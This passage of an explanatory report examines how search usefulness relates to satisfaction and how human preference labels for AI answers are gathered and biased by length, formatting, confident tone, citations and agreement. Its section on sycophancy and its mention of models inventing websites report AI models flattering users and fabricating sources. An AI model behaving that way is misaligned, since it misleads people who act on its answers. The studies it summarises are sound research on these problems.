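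Researchers assigned the search tasks in both studies, so even the searchers' ratings only approximate the judgments of people with questions of their own. Someone who is actually about to fly might be stricter about which pages on baggage count as useful.

### Success depends more on usefulness than satisfaction does

Jiang and colleagues tested whether it matters if searchers are asked about relevance or usefulness, or whether only the choice of judge matters. They compared the page ratings with the students' ratings of each session as a whole. They reported adjusted R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a statistical model accounts for, adjusted downward for the number of variables in the model. Every model included background facts such as the student's familiarity with the topic and the number of queries and clicks.

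| Page ratings in the model | Satisfaction | Success | Frustration | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Usefulness, rated afterwards | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Relevance and four other aspects | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Usefulness and four other aspects | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Usefulness explained success twice as well as relevance did (0.36 against 0.18), but it explained satisfaction hardly any better (0.25 against 0.23). Beyond what the background facts explain about success, usefulness added more than three times as much as relevance (0.25 against 0.07). So the choice of criterion matters, at least for explaining whether people think they have achieved their goal.

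"Success" here is how well students said they had fulfilled the goal of the task. The usefulness question also mentioned the task, which may account for some of the link between usefulness and success. But the same students rated relevance and usefulness at the same time, so generous rating can't explain the large difference in how closely the two were linked to success.

The weak result for satisfaction also suggests that the advantage of usefulness in Mao and colleagues' table may partly reflect who gave the ratings. In their data, usefulness ratings tracked satisfaction much better than relevance grades did, but only the usefulness ratings came from the searchers themselves. When searchers also graded relevance, in Jiang and colleagues' study, most of that advantage disappeared. The comparison is imperfect because Mao and colleagues' table concerns satisfaction with single queries, while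 Jiang and colleagues asked about whole sessions.

The other four aspects were novelty (how much new information students got from each page), effort (how much they spent on it), understandability (how easy it was to follow) and reliability (how trustworthy it seemed). Adding students' ratings of these aspects to relevance raised the figure for satisfaction from 0.23 to 0.31 and for effort from 0.10 to 0.33. Together, relevance and the four ratings explained satisfaction as well as usefulness did.

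Students were more satisfied when the pages they opened were more useful on average and when at least one page gave them a lot of new information. Success was associated with the same two ratings and with finding at least one page that was very easy to follow. Sessions felt like more work when they included a page that was hard to follow or took a lot of effort.

Trustworthiness was not significantly linked to satisfaction, success or any of the other outcomes. Jiang and colleagues suspect that Google's top results were nearly all reliable, leaving too little variation to detect an effect. *Understanding Ephemeral State of Relevance*, their companion paper on the same sessions (Jiang, He and colleagues), suggests that people may not be able to judge credibility correctly in the middle of a search. The woman who asked about ibuprofen would face the same difficulty if she saw only the reassuring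 reply.

The companion paper also examined whether it is worth interrupting people to ask about usefulness while they search. The question during the search asked what the student *got* from the page, and the later one asked what the page *provided*. Novelty mattered more to the ratings during the search, probably because a page that repeats an earlier one still provides information but gives the reader little new. Ratings during the search explained satisfaction slightly better than later ones did (0.29 against 0.25), but the advantage disappeared once the model included the other aspects, perhaps because ten minutes is too short for a person's needs to change much.

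The ratings overlap so much that the data may not be able to separate Saracevic's five kinds of relevance. In *Searching for Relevance in the Relevance of Search*, Toms, O'Brien and colleagues (2005) looked for all five in data from 48 people who each completed four web searches. They chose measures for each kind and used factor analysis, which finds groups of measures that vary together. The five kinds merged into three, which the researchers identified with the user, the system and the task. This supports distinguishing satisfaction, which concerns the user's state, from usefulness, which concerns progress on the task. But the data came from an earlier study, and factor analysis can only group the measures it is given, so different measures might have produced a different number of groups.

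### When relevance does predict satisfaction

Some studies have found a much closer link between relevance and satisfaction than Mao and colleagues did. In *How well does result relevance predict session satisfaction?* (2007), Huffman and Hochster called the relationship "surprisingly strong". According to *Predicting satisfaction with search* (2008), a blog post about the paper, the two Google researchers could predict satisfaction from little more than the relevance of the first three results for a session's first query. They gave the first result much more weight when the query was navigational, meaning the person wanted a particular website.

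When Mao and colleagues applied Huffman and Hochster's relevance measure to their own data, it correlated with satisfaction at only 0.229. The mix of searches may explain part of the difference between the two studies. For a navigational query, the right site is both relevant and useful, and almost every other result is neither. The TREC tasks were more open-ended. Liu also lists Huffman and Hochster's study as one in which assessors supplied the satisfaction ratings. If outsiders judged both relevance and satisfaction, their shared point of view may explain some of the agreement in that study.

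Correlations were also high when searchers graded relevance themselves. Al-Maskari, Sanderson and Clough (2007), in *The Relationship between IR Effectiveness Measures and User Satisfaction*, asked 26 people to search Google, grade the first ten pages from their best query and rate their satisfaction with the results. The sum of the relevance grades correlated with satisfaction at 0.60 to 0.79, depending on whether the satisfaction question was about accuracy, coverage or ranking. The tasks probably raised these correlations, since a typical one was to find pages with relevant information about Mozart, and Cole and colleagues accept that relevance matters for that kind of goal.

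In the same study, nDCG correlated only weakly with satisfaction (0.10 to 0.26). Because nDCG is normalised, ten marginal pages get the same perfect score of 1 as ten excellent ones, even though the searchers noticed the difference.

Relevance also detects large differences better than small ones. Sirotkin (2011), in *Predicting user preferences*, showed 31 first-year students two lists of results side by side, one in a search engine's original order and the other shuffled at random. The students chose the better list and later graded individual pages for relevance. This experiment is the closest of these to a preference label because the students chose between two answers to one query.

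Sirotkin scored each metric by subtracting its wrong predictions from its right ones and dividing by the number of choices. The best score was 0.84, for nDCG over the first seven or eight results. If the metric made a prediction every time, that would mean 92 right and 8 wrong out of 100. The score is somewhat inflated because Sirotkin tuned the metrics on the same data. A shuffled list should also be easy to beat, but students preferred it about 26 percent of the time.

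Sirotkin describes a 2008 experiment by Al-Maskari and others in which satisfaction clearly followed average precision, a relevance metric, when one system scored four times as high as the other. Real systems usually differ by much less than that, and the relationship had almost vanished when the gap was 30 percent.

All of these studies only observe relevance and satisfaction together. In another experiment that Liu describes, researchers changed the relevance of what people saw. They gave 35 participants result pages that included a special block, such as images, news or a download link. The block matched either the query or a similar but wrong one, such as basketball shoes for someone looking for football shoes. Off-topic images made people less satisfied than no images. On-topic download links made people more satisfied, but on-topic images didn't. News made no significant difference,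 whether it was on topic or not. Outside assessors who rated the same searches gave slightly higher satisfaction ratings for on-topic images and lower ratings for on-topic news. The effect of relevance on satisfaction therefore depended on the type of result, and outside assessors didn't always predict it correctly.

### Satisfied failures and unsatisfied successes

Even with a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8, some people can be pleased with a search that failed or annoyed by one that worked. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) studied these two mismatches in *"Satisfaction with Failure" or "Unsatisfied Success"*.

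Usability testing, in which people try to complete set tasks with a product, gives an idea of how often people fail at something and are still satisfied. MeasuringU's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* found that about 27 percent of people who had failed a task still gave it at least 80 percent of the maximum score, and on seven-point scales 18 percent gave it the full seven. Those tests weren't of search engines, and the rate in search could be higher or lower. It might well be higher when someone is looking for a fact, because a wrong answer can look just like a right one, whereas a person who can't complete a purchase usually knows it.

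Users can be unsatisfied with a successful search if it takes too long. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2016) found that satisfaction depended heavily on completing the task when people made a phone call through a voice assistant, but mainly on the amount of effort when they planned a night out. A satisfaction score of 3 could therefore mean that the call never connected or that the restaurant took twenty minutes to find.

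The main experiments can't show how often either mismatch occurs in everyday searching, because most participants were students, usually 25 to 30 per experiment, working on assigned tasks in a laboratory. There is less evidence on people who search for a living. Cleverley, Burnett and Muir, in *Exploratory information searching in the enterprise*, studied 26 experienced professionals and found no earlier research on what causes success in open-ended searches at work.

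Usefulness in these experiments is self-reported, a problem that a larger and more varied sample would not solve. A student who found a page with last year's baggage rules, believed it and stopped searching would probably have rated the page useful, the task successful and the search satisfying. All three ratings would agree, but the student would have given them before discovering the mistake.

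## Who labels preference data, and what are they asked?

Most preference labels come from paid annotators, volunteers who try models on public websites, or ordinary chatbot users. Paid annotators often judge answers to other people's questions, while volunteers and users judge answers to their own, usually before acting on those answers. Nearly all of them have to pick the "better", "preferred" or "more helpful" answer, but developers vary in how fully they define those words.

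### Annotators who judge other people's questions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. This was a quick way to collect comparisons, since one ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. OpenAI's customers wrote about four fifths of the prompts, and contractors wrote the rest.

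The contractors had to "infer the intent of the user who wrote the prompt" and skip any prompt whose task was very unclear. The prompts gave them little context. Half were no longer than 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, and contractors marked about 8 percent as ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor might read a prompt differently from how the customer meant it.

While contractors were labelling training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them that "being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful" for most tasks. OpenAI therefore graded the finished model by different priorities from those the reward model had learned. A contractor who thought the reassuring reply about ibuprofen gave the woman what she asked for, but doubted that it was true, could reasonably have ranked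 it first under the training instructions and last under the evaluation instructions.

Under the evaluation guidelines, a helpful output should "follow the user's intention, and help the user solve their task", which is close to a definition of usefulness. For borderline cases, though, contractors were to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant", so they were predicting their own satisfaction.

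Early in the project, contractors also judged whether each output was "potentially harmful". OpenAI replaced this question with narrower ones, such as whether the text contained violent content, because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Judging usefulness requires the same speculation, since it also depends on what the person does next, but OpenAI kept asking about helpfulness.

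In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA had annotators rate each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate ratings let a developer see when an annotator found an answer accurate but wordy.

The split still leaves "helpful" vague. The guidelines define it as "how useful and helpful the response is" and also call it an overall quality rating. An answer gets a 4 if it is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", and a 2 if it "did not fully satisfy what the user was looking for", so one scale combines usefulness, obedience to the prompt and satisfaction. In a worked example, the user asks for a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments. The reply "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, and a full sentence saying the same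 thing gets a 3.

The annotators' helpfulness ratings closely tracked their correctness ratings, with a correlation of 0.943, so one accounts for about 89 percent of the variation in the other. Helpfulness and verbosity correlate at only 0.06. The helpfulness and correctness ratings overlap by design, because the guidelines' definition of correctness includes completing the task, and the same people gave both ratings in one sitting. It may also be that factual accuracy matters most to helpfulness.

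More than 95 percent of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. To avoid licensing problems, NVIDIA removed ChatGPT's replies from the longer conversations and had its own model write new ones. In one example, a user wants to calm an acquaintance who is about to resign. The substitute reply suggests humour, and the user's next message asks for a joke about resigning. This exchange makes sense, but Wang and colleagues admit that others contain contradictions. In all the altered conversations, annotators judge the last reply in an exchange that never took place, which makes it even harder to tell what the user really wanted.

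The same team later added direct comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Annotators decided whether one answer was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both answers if both were very bad. They were told to consider instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to choose the shorter answer if everything else was equal. They were also told to "search the internet when they are unsure about correctness".

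In these comparisons, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. Those preferences don't necessarily reflect differences in usefulness, because the guidelines allow annotators to choose "slightly better" based on personal taste.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited specialists to label a larger dataset. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, software work experience to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. They could use a search engine but not AI tools. Overall helpfulness now came first, as the "main indicator of overall response quality", with correctness second.

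One example in the guidelines comes close to a rule for judging usefulness. A user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, and the other gets the date and city right but names England. Labelers should prefer the first answer, even though it contains more mistakes, because the user wanted to know the winner.

However, annotators had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the ibuprofen question would never have received a label. A pleasing but wrong answer can be especially harmful in these areas. A reward model trained only on this dataset would have to generalize from labels on other subjects to score the three replies.

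The strength of a preference may also depend on which company manages the annotators. Annotators hired through Scale AI, who labeled the English prompts, tended to express strong preferences, while those hired through Translated, who labeled the other languages, chose "slightly better" more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two firms trained people differently, though the prompts in other languages may also have been easier, which would make the differences between answers smaller.

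### People who judge answers to their own questions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic had crowdworkers hold their own conversations with its models. At each turn, the worker saw two replies, chose "the more helpful and honest response", and continued the conversation with it. For a separate dataset on harm, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

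Anthropic largely let workers "use their own intuitions to define 'helpfulness'", hoping that a variety of views would make up for the lack of a strict definition. In its longer instructions, it suggested that workers ask whether a reply was a "thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt to either directly help me" or to draw out information that would help later. It also noted that someone in a difficult personal situation might need empathy, while someone with a practical question would want a concise answer.

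The workers were often just testing the model, although the word "me" suggests a first-party judgment. Anthropic sent them ideas to try, such as asking the model "Who are you?" or pasting in a Wikipedia article and requesting a summary. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) sorted 6,501 items from the dataset by the human values they expressed. About 37 percent involved seeking information for a specific use and 31 percent involved knowledge for its own sake, which resembles Patrick Wilson's distinction between concerns and interests. But the researchers had only the text, so they couldn't tell whether a worker who asked for a packing list had a trip planned.

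Anthropic asked the workers to check specific claims and warned them that the model often made up websites, but they still often preferred replies containing links that didn't work. This suggests that some of them had little need for the answers, since someone who needed the page would have clicked the link and found that it was broken.

The interface let workers show how strongly they preferred a reply. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal, regardless of strength.

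*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. The researchers wanted to record how people's standards differ, so they gave no guidance on what makes an answer good. Each participant wrote an opening message, received up to four answers from different models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. Unlike a forced choice, the slider let participants rate every answer as bad.

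The researchers asked participants to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. They also instructed the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway the ratings. An answer that short can give an opinion on a controversy but not much practical help.

Before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues also asked people what they valued in a chatbot. Afterwards, they asked why people had chosen a particular answer. The two sets of responses correlated only weakly. The topics or the available models may explain some of the difference, but the weak correlation suggests that developers can't learn what people will choose just by asking about their priorities. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistencies in the slider ratings.

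The best-known source of volunteer judgments is Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. It had gathered more than 240,000 votes by the time Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes that one is better, that they tie or that both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site then reveals the models' names. According to LMArena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings.

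Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to "decide which answer best fits your needs" and then "choose your preferred response". The first instruction is about usefulness and the second is about preference, but visitors have only one vote to answer both. If the useful answer is unwelcome, as it was for the woman with the sore back, they have to decide which instruction to follow. In an introduction to the site, LMArena presents this freedom as part of the design: "You decide. Everyone votes differently".

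Visitors can continue the conversation before voting. They can also check a fact or try out some advice, but the vote doesn't record whether they did. Chiang and colleagues found that votes agreed well with expert raters' judgments, which is some evidence that visitors aren't choosing at random. But an expert who reads the same two answers doesn't know what the visitor needed.

Many chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. The person who presses one asked the question, knows the circumstances behind it, and can rate the reply after trying its advice. However, developers usually don't define what a thumbs-up means, so it might mean that the advice worked, that it looked plausible or that the reply was funny. People who press the buttons may also differ from those who don't. Each rating applies to one reply rather than a pair, so developers have to convert it into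 a preference or train on it in another way.

### What can each design measure?

The last column of the table gives the most that a label could measure under favourable conditions.

| Design | Whose question? | Context the judge sees | Checking or using the answer first | Scale | Construct at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mostly a customer's | The prompt | No use | Ranking of 4 to 9 answers | An outsider's estimate of usefulness |
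| HelpSteer2 and its preferences | A stranger's | The prompt and any earlier turns, with replies rewritten | Web search, no use | Five ratings from 0 to 4, then a choice with three strengths | An outsider's estimate of usefulness, with correctness rated separately |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | A stranger's | Same | Web search but no AI tools, no use | A choice with three strengths, or neither | A specialist's estimate of usefulness |
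| Anthropic's helpfulness data | The judge's, often invented | The whole conversation | Facts could be checked, but Anthropic expected little checking | A choice with strengths, reduced to two options | Expected usefulness if the need was real, otherwise satisfaction |
| PRISM | The judge's, often on a set theme | The whole conversation | Not required | Slider from 1 to 100 | Immediate satisfaction |
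| Arena | The judge's, real or invented | The whole conversation | Possible but not recorded | One answer, a tie or both bad | Expected usefulness if the need was real, otherwise satisfaction |
| Thumbs buttons | The user's | The conversation and the user's own situation | Possible but not recorded | Up or down | Usefulness, if the user rates the answer after acting on it |

In Mao and colleagues' experiment, outsiders' estimates of usefulness matched searchers' own ratings poorly. Annotators of AI answers generally have less information than those outsiders had, because they see a prompt but no record of what the person did next.

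First-party judgments can still be worse in some respects. The woman who asked about ibuprofen knows which tablets she takes and what she wants, but she asked because she didn't know the pharmacology. A pharmacist could see at once that the reassurance is dangerous, and even an untrained annotator might find this out through a web search. If the woman and the pharmacist both judged the replies immediately, the pharmacist's label would probably measure usefulness better, provided she had mentioned her tablets in the question.

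### What is missing when the question is invented?

Suppose a visitor to Arena types "Can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets?" just to see how two models handle a medical question. The visitor wrote the question, so their vote counts as a first-party judgment. But they don't take any tablets, so they can't tell whether advice about ACE inhibitors applies to them. If one model asks which tablets they take, a real patient could answer in a few seconds and get better advice. The visitor has to make up an answer, and may well vote for the model that answered straight away.

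A wrong answer won't harm the visitor's own health, so they also have less reason to read carefully or look anything up. After voting, they never find out which answer would have worked.

One advantage of invented questions is that testers can ask about things they already know. A pharmacist who tries the ibuprofen question can recognise the correct reply immediately, so their vote may measure accuracy better than a patient's would. But it is a poor test of whether a patient could understand the reply and act on it, because the pharmacist doesn't need the explanation.

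Votes from people with a real need avoid some of these problems, but these people usually vote before they have acted on either answer. At that point, the woman herself might still have chosen the reassurance.

In programming, the person labelling an answer is more likely to need it, understand it and use it. *DSArena* (2026) describes an earlier platform, Copilot Arena, that shows developers two code completions inside their usual editor. They know the surrounding program, can usually recognise bad code, and will soon find out whether the completion runs. They may choose before finding out, but they have a practical reason to choose well. *DSArena* itself applies the arena format to whole data analyses and collects voters' reasons and technical records of how each analysis ran, so researchers can compare which report people preferred with whether the work behind it succeeded.

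### How much do human preference labels still matter?

When software can check the result, as in mathematics and much programming, developers don't need anyone to say which answer is better. For other tasks, an AI model can choose between two answers or score them against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that developers who use rewards a program can check still stress the need for human feedback where answers are hard to verify. Their example is a request for an engaging story, since no program can test whether the plot is good. Advice is only partly checkable. A program could check a reply about ibuprofen against a database of drug interactions, but it could not check whether a worried patient would understand the warning and follow it.

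AI judges can fill some of that gap, though *HelpSteer3-Preference* lists several drawbacks. Two earlier datasets replaced human annotators with GPT-4, whose labels were better than low-quality human ones but included its own mistakes. GPT-4 chose the better answer 86.0 percent of the time on a standard test, substantially less often than the best reward models trained on careful human labels. It also favoured its own answers. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and models have improved so much since then that its accuracy is a poor guide to AI judges in 2026. However, greater ability doesn't automatically stop a model from favouring its own answers.

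Human labels can also be used to train an AI judge. Wang and colleagues trained a model to read written scoring guidelines, reason about two answers and then predict the annotators' scores and preference, with higher rewards for closer predictions. They tested the resulting judges on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A judge built from a model already trained to reason scored 75.1 percent, while one built with the same labels from a model without that training scored only 53.4 percent. Most of the ability to recognise a good answer came from the underlying model rather than the labels.

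According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists to annotate data in May 2025, even though they had the strongest models. This is reasonable evidence that AI judges hadn't replaced people by then, but weaker evidence about preference labels, because specialists may also write example answers or rubrics. The claim also comes from NVIDIA, which was releasing a dataset of human labels at the time and so had a reason to emphasise their value.

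Preferences can also matter after training, when a company decides which version of a model to release. LMArena says that developers test unreleased models on its site under code names, and that the votes can influence which ones they release. It also says it shares some feedback with developers to help them improve their models. LMArena benefits from appearing influential, but if its account is right, votes can affect even a model that wasn't trained on them.

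Outsiders cannot work out what share of a leading model's training depends on human preferences. *HelpSteer2* notes that Meta reported more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, but for Llama 3 gave only a combined total of 10 million preference labels and example answers. Even an exact count would be a poor measure of how much the labels matter. In the same study, a reward model trained on about 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 percent on the standard test, while the same base model scored 73.9 percent after training on Anthropic's 2022 data, which contains more than 160,000 pairs.

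## Which features of an answer decide which one is preferred?

People mostly choose answers that address the request directly. Among those, they tend to favour answers that are longer, have headings and lists, sound confident or cite more sources. They also reward accuracy but often miss errors, especially in assertive answers. These effects vary between datasets, and some reverse.

### Estimating what a feature is worth

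Search researchers have often asked people what they look for. In 2005, Tombros, Ruthven and Jose gave 24 people three search tasks each and had them point out the features they used to decide whether a web page was useful. The researchers grouped the features under headings such as content, structure and quality, and compared them across tasks and stages of the search.

But people's stated priorities can be a poor guide to their choices, as the PRISM data suggested, so most research on preference labels works backwards from the choices. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with each answer's reward replaced by a weighted sum of its features:

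log-odds of A over B = w₁ × (difference in feature 1) + w₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

The log-odds are ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the judge prefers A. They are 0 when both answers are equally likely to win and positive when A is more likely to win. Researchers find the weights that best predict the labels and treat a large weight as a sign that the feature matters.

Suppose the fitted weights are 0.3 for every extra 100 words and 0.8 for a warm tone. Answer A has 250 words and a neutral tone, and answer B has 50 words and a warm one. The extra 200 words add 0.6 to A's log-odds and B's warmth subtracts 0.8, which leaves −0.2. The formula gives A a 45 percent chance of winning. If B were neutral too, A's chance would be 65 percent. In this model, a warm tone helps an answer as much as about 270 extra words.

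The weights become unreliable when features occur together. If one answer in every pair is both warm and 100 words longer than the other, and it wins 75 percent of the time, its log-odds of winning are 1.10. A weight of 1.10 for length and 0 for warmth would fit perfectly, but so would 0 for length and 1.10 for warmth, or 0.55 for each. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because researchers would need pairs in which the warm answer is the shorter one.

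Omitted features cause a different error. If longer answers tend to be more complete, and the model has no feature for completeness, the weight on length will reflect the effect of completeness. Someone reading the weights would conclude that people like long answers, when they may only like complete ones.

### Length, formatting and tone

In *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group LMSYS applied this method to votes on Chatbot Arena, which it ran at the time. The site's ordinary ranking gives each AI model one score, fitted to its wins and losses. LMSYS added four features of the answers: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. It divided each difference between two answers by their total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much bigger gap than 520 against 500. The table shows the weights for three versions of the analysis.

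| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Length had by far the largest weight. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, one that is longer by one unit on LMSYS's normalised scale would win 56 percent of the time. The weight for lists fell by nearly three quarters once the analysis included length, presumably because long answers contain more lists and much of the effect of length had been attributed to lists.

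Adjusting for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th in the overall ranking and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while the top model stayed first. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS adjusted only for length, eight when it adjusted only for formatting, and six when it adjusted for both. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which features the analyst counts as style. LMSYS also warned that length and quality may have a common cause. Explaining the reasoning step by step, for instance, may make an answer both longer and better.

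Arena later added emoji and tone to the adjustment, using a language model to classify the tone of each reply. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, but only 54 percent of the time. Arena suspects this is because some prompts, such as "Roast me", ask for a harsh reply.

How strongly voters prefer longer answers also depends on the request. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that can search the web. Voters tended to prefer longer answers across all requests, where length had a weight of 0.334, but the preference was much weaker when people wanted to look up a fact, where the weight was 0.156.

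### Confident wording hides errors

Votes alone can't show whether people are swayed by confidence or whether confident answers are just better. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by varying the tone of answers. They asked models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked 300 answers for errors themselves.

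| Hidden instruction about tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, yet crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Crowdworkers reported errors in cautious answers at more than half the rate researchers did, but in assertive answers at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so either many of them didn't or the confident tone made them feel they didn't need to.

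The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and knew what they were testing for. The models were much weaker than those of 2026, so the error rates are out of date. But the experiment is mainly about readers, and there is little reason to think people have become better at spotting mistakes that are stated confidently.

Even errors that crowdworkers noticed had a limited effect on quality ratings. In an earlier round with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it far less. The wording of the question may partly explain this. Crowdworkers had to imagine they had sent the prompt and say how happy they would be with the answer, which is closer to predicted satisfaction than to usefulness.

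The same round included answers that the model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked them as irrelevant. They also marked them as less factually accurate, although an irrelevant answer can still be accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then influences their other judgments. If so, asking for separate ratings of correctness and helpfulness, as HelpSteer2 did, won't fully separate the two.

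In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A false statement is harder to notice than a short answer because spotting it requires knowledge or a search.

### Agreement with the user

An answer that agrees with the user's opinion may also have an advantage. AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its causes in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and used these comparisons to fit a logistic model of the annotators'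 choices.

The model correctly predicted 71.3 percent of the choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. GPT-4 had recorded agreement with stated and implied views separately, but the two overlapped so much that Sharma and colleagues reported only their combined effect.

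They then ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that argued persuasively for the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes show that they found a bad argument convincing, rather than that they were flattered by a reply that agreed with them. Someone who already held the belief might have been easier to convince.

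Agreement isn't always a fault. If the woman with the sore back says she thinks ibuprofen is risky with her tablets, a good answer agrees with her. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore considered whether the user was right, using a language model to judge the user's claims and score how far each answer agreed with them. For each dataset, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The third dataset in the table, Community Alignment, contains choices by annotators in five countries.

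| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple story that annotators teach models to flatter people. Their conclusion seems right for Community Alignment and mostly right for Anthropic's data, where the preference for agreement shrinks when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter.

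The result for Chatbot Arena is harder to excuse because its largest gap in the table is for claims of that kind. The gap may be that large because Arena's voters write their own prompts, so an answer that takes the user's side in a quarrel takes the voter's side. Anthropic's crowdworkers, however, were often only testing the model. The gaps are raw counts that don't adjust for length or tone, so some of the effect may come from agreeable answers being longer or warmer.

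### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations can impress people who never open them. In the *Search Arena* votes, people tended to prefer answers with more citations. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim it was cited for. The number of supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 in predicting preference, and the number of irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect in either direction.

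Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly equal weights, which suggests that many voters saw only that a citation was there and didn't open the link. Anthropic had noticed something similar when its crowdworkers preferred replies with links that didn't work.

However, some of the "irrelevant" citations led to loosely related pages, and others to pages that supported a weaker version of the claim, so a curious reader might still have found them useful. The number of citations may also reflect how thoroughly the model searched, and a more thorough search could improve the answer in ways the analysis didn't measure.

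The weights for different kinds of source are easy to misread. Citing Wikipedia counted slightly against an answer (−0.071), while citing technology sites such as Stack Overflow counted slightly in its favour (0.073). The Wikipedia result doesn't necessarily mean that voters distrust Wikipedia. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date. In one case, a user asked about sports news and chose an answer that cited a news outlet with more recent information.

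### The same feature can help in one dataset and hurt in another

All these analyses start from features that researchers thought of in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead used software to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, and a language model to describe each difference. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so their results can't show how much correctness matters.

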